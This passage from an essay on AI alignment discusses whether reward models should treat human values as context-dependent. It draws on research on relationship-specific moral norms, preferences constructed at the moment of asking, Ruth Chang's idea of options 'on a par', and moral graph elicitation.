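Moral judgements give some evidence that people apply separate norms in different contexts. Most people would blame a mother who could easily feed her hungry child and didn't, but not a restaurant owner who turned away a hungry person who couldn't pay. In another example, from *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025), people tolerate cruel remarks about weight from parents but not from colleagues.

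In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether such differences follow a pattern. They first asked a representative sample of 423 Americans what people should expect from 20 kinds of relationship. The table gives the average answers for three of these relationships, on a scale from −100 (the relationship strongly shouldn't serve the function) to 100 (it strongly should).

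| | Care | Reciprocity | Hierarchy | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic partners | 92 | 85 | −14 | 95 |
| Housemates | 25 | 87 | −4 | −52 |
| Boss and employee | 8 | 29 | 85 | −92 |

Another 1,320 people then judged how wrong 12 everyday acts would be, such as walking away from someone who is crying. Each person considered only one of ten relationships. The first group's expectations predicted the second group's judgements. A model that used them explained 69% of the variation in average judgements, while models based on genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence each explained 44%. None of those three factors was a significant predictor, so the 44% probably came from other variables in the models, such as how unusual an act was. The expectations therefore seem to have added about 25 points. (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024) later corrected several reporting errors,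 which didn't affect the conclusions.)

This is good evidence that moral standards depend on the relationship, but it doesn't show that each relationship needs its own reward function. Just four numbers per relationship captured much of the difference, so one reward model could take those numbers, or a description of the relationship, as input. Earp and colleagues tested their predictions on new people but not on new relationships. Fitting the model to nine relationships and predicting judgements about the tenth would test transfer more directly.

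Reciprocity was an exception. Pairs of relationships that differed more in expected care also differed more in how people judged failures of care, with a correlation of 0.50. For reciprocity, the correlation was −0.10. Earp and colleagues suspect the word covers two different norms. Business partners keep track of who owes what, while friends respond to each other's needs. A reward model with a single "reciprocity" score would combine the two norms.

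The same relationship can also have different norms in different cultures. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which American wives thought a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, while Egyptian wives thought the opposite. It is unclear which human relationship, if any, an assistant should imitate. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025) proposes studying the question directly.

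### Preferences made on the spot

Both of these views assume that people have values or norms to report when someone asks. Experiments published in 1971 by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave reason to doubt this. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price and more on the chance of winning when they choose.

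If people's answers depend on the form of the question, then the form is part of the context. Developers could train different reward models from the same people by collecting comparisons or ratings out of 100, and neither model would reflect a preference that existed before the question was asked.

Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the inconsistent scores in PRISM, don't conclude that constructed preferences are worthless. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it. Training on that preference can be reasonable if the variation comes from weighing real considerations, but much less so if it comes from the order of the answers or the wording of the question. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, and a reward model shouldn't learn that difference as a value.

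They also say that repeating questions wouldn't reveal when annotators interpret a word differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can answer consistently for years. Their disagreement would look like a difference in values, and a developer might build a personal reward model for each of them when a clearer question would have been enough.

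The best reply to this sceptical view is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue. These could last longer than any particular choice, which would fit the pattern in PRISM, where people's general wishes were much more stable than their scores.

If people construct most of their preferences when asked, a separate reward function for each context would mainly record how developers asked their questions. Developers would do better to vary the wording, order and format, train on the preferences that stay the same across these changes, and treat the rest as uncertain. This view would look weaker if people answered hard questions about values the same way in every format and those answers predicted their choices in unfamiliar settings.

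### When neither answer is better

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether a comforting reply is better than a candid one until we say what the reply is for. This resembles Walzer's view, but the consideration behind a comparison needn't belong to an institution or a social role, and it can change from one sentence to the next.

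Chang also argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equally good. Suppose someone's dog has died, and we judge a comforting reply and a candid one by how well each would help the owner. We find neither better. Then we fix a clumsy sentence in the candid reply, which improves it slightly. If the original replies had been equally good, the improved one would now be better than the comforting one. But we may still think that neither is better, in which case the originals weren't equally good.

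The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this. Suppose people split evenly between the comforting reply and the original candid reply, and prefer the improved candid reply to the original candid one 90% of the time. The first two replies must then have equal scores, so the model must predict that the improved reply also beats the comforting one 90% of the time. If the true figure is 55%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

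Such a result wouldn't prove Chang right, though. Comparing a comforting reply with a candid one involves many more uncertain judgements than comparing two drafts of the same reply that differ in one sentence. People could have an exact value for each reply and still split 55 to 45 because they make bigger errors on harder comparisons.

A reward model based on Chang's view would need the consideration as an input and would sometimes return no winner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such incomplete preferences with several scores or a range of values. The designer would still have to decide what the policy does when there is no winner, and asking the user is one sensible option.

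The evidence so far is mixed. Annotators in *Safe RLHF* agreed somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, as Chang's view would predict. But the raters in Pan and colleagues' analysis often disagreed even about a single named criterion. The evidence against Chang would be stronger if people traded comfort for candour at a steady rate across many situations without being told what the reply was for.

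### Asking for values and their contexts together

Chang thinks people can resolve some conflicts by finding a more comprehensive value that shows when each original value should take priority. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, turned this idea into a procedure called moral graph elicitation. They argue that many conflicts over values are illusory because people are either repeating slogans or thinking of different contexts.

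Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl's request for advice as she considered an abortion, a question about a boy who wouldn't do his homework, or one about the weapons rioters used on January 6th. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what to consider in a good answer, and followed up slogans with questions about the participant's own choices or a person they admired.

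The result was a "values card", a short list of things to attend to when choosing. The card leaves out concerns that are only a means to an end. If someone were choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, the card would include whether it allows an intimate conversation, but not whether it is open. The format also separates values that share a name. "Honesty" could become one card about admitting the limits of the evidence and another about speaking from the heart.

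GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" to mean that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns, so the person no longer needs the old value in that context. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new one.

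Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values in each context with PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages, which counts indirect support. If one participant thinks A is wiser than B and another thinks D is wiser than A, both judgements help D. To train a model, a developer would identify the context of a conversation, look up the highest-ranked value for that context, and have people or another model score answers against it. They left this training for later work. It would depend on identifying the right context, which has proved difficult for judges and routers.

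A trial with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, produced 85 values and 100 arrows between them. The arrows formed only one small cycle, and 89% of participants thought their own value was placed fairly. "Informed autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise, though the result covers only one value on one question.

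Participants may have agreed partly because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could check this by showing other participants an equally persuasive story in which the person changes in the opposite direction.

Klingefjord and colleagues' test of whether values generalise is the most relevant to the dispute. Participants saw a mixture of cards from their own scenario and the other two, and picked the ones that would be wise to apply in their own. They picked cards from the same scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success, because the cards carried over to new situations. But the result fits poorly with their premise that values are highly contextual. If advice about abortion and advice about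 homework called for different values, participants should have preferred the cards written for their own question.

How the researchers selected the cards may explain the result. They showed each participant the six candidates closest in meaning to the participant's own value, so cards that fitted only another scenario would rarely have appeared. A random selection would give a fairer estimate of how far the values carry over between scenarios.
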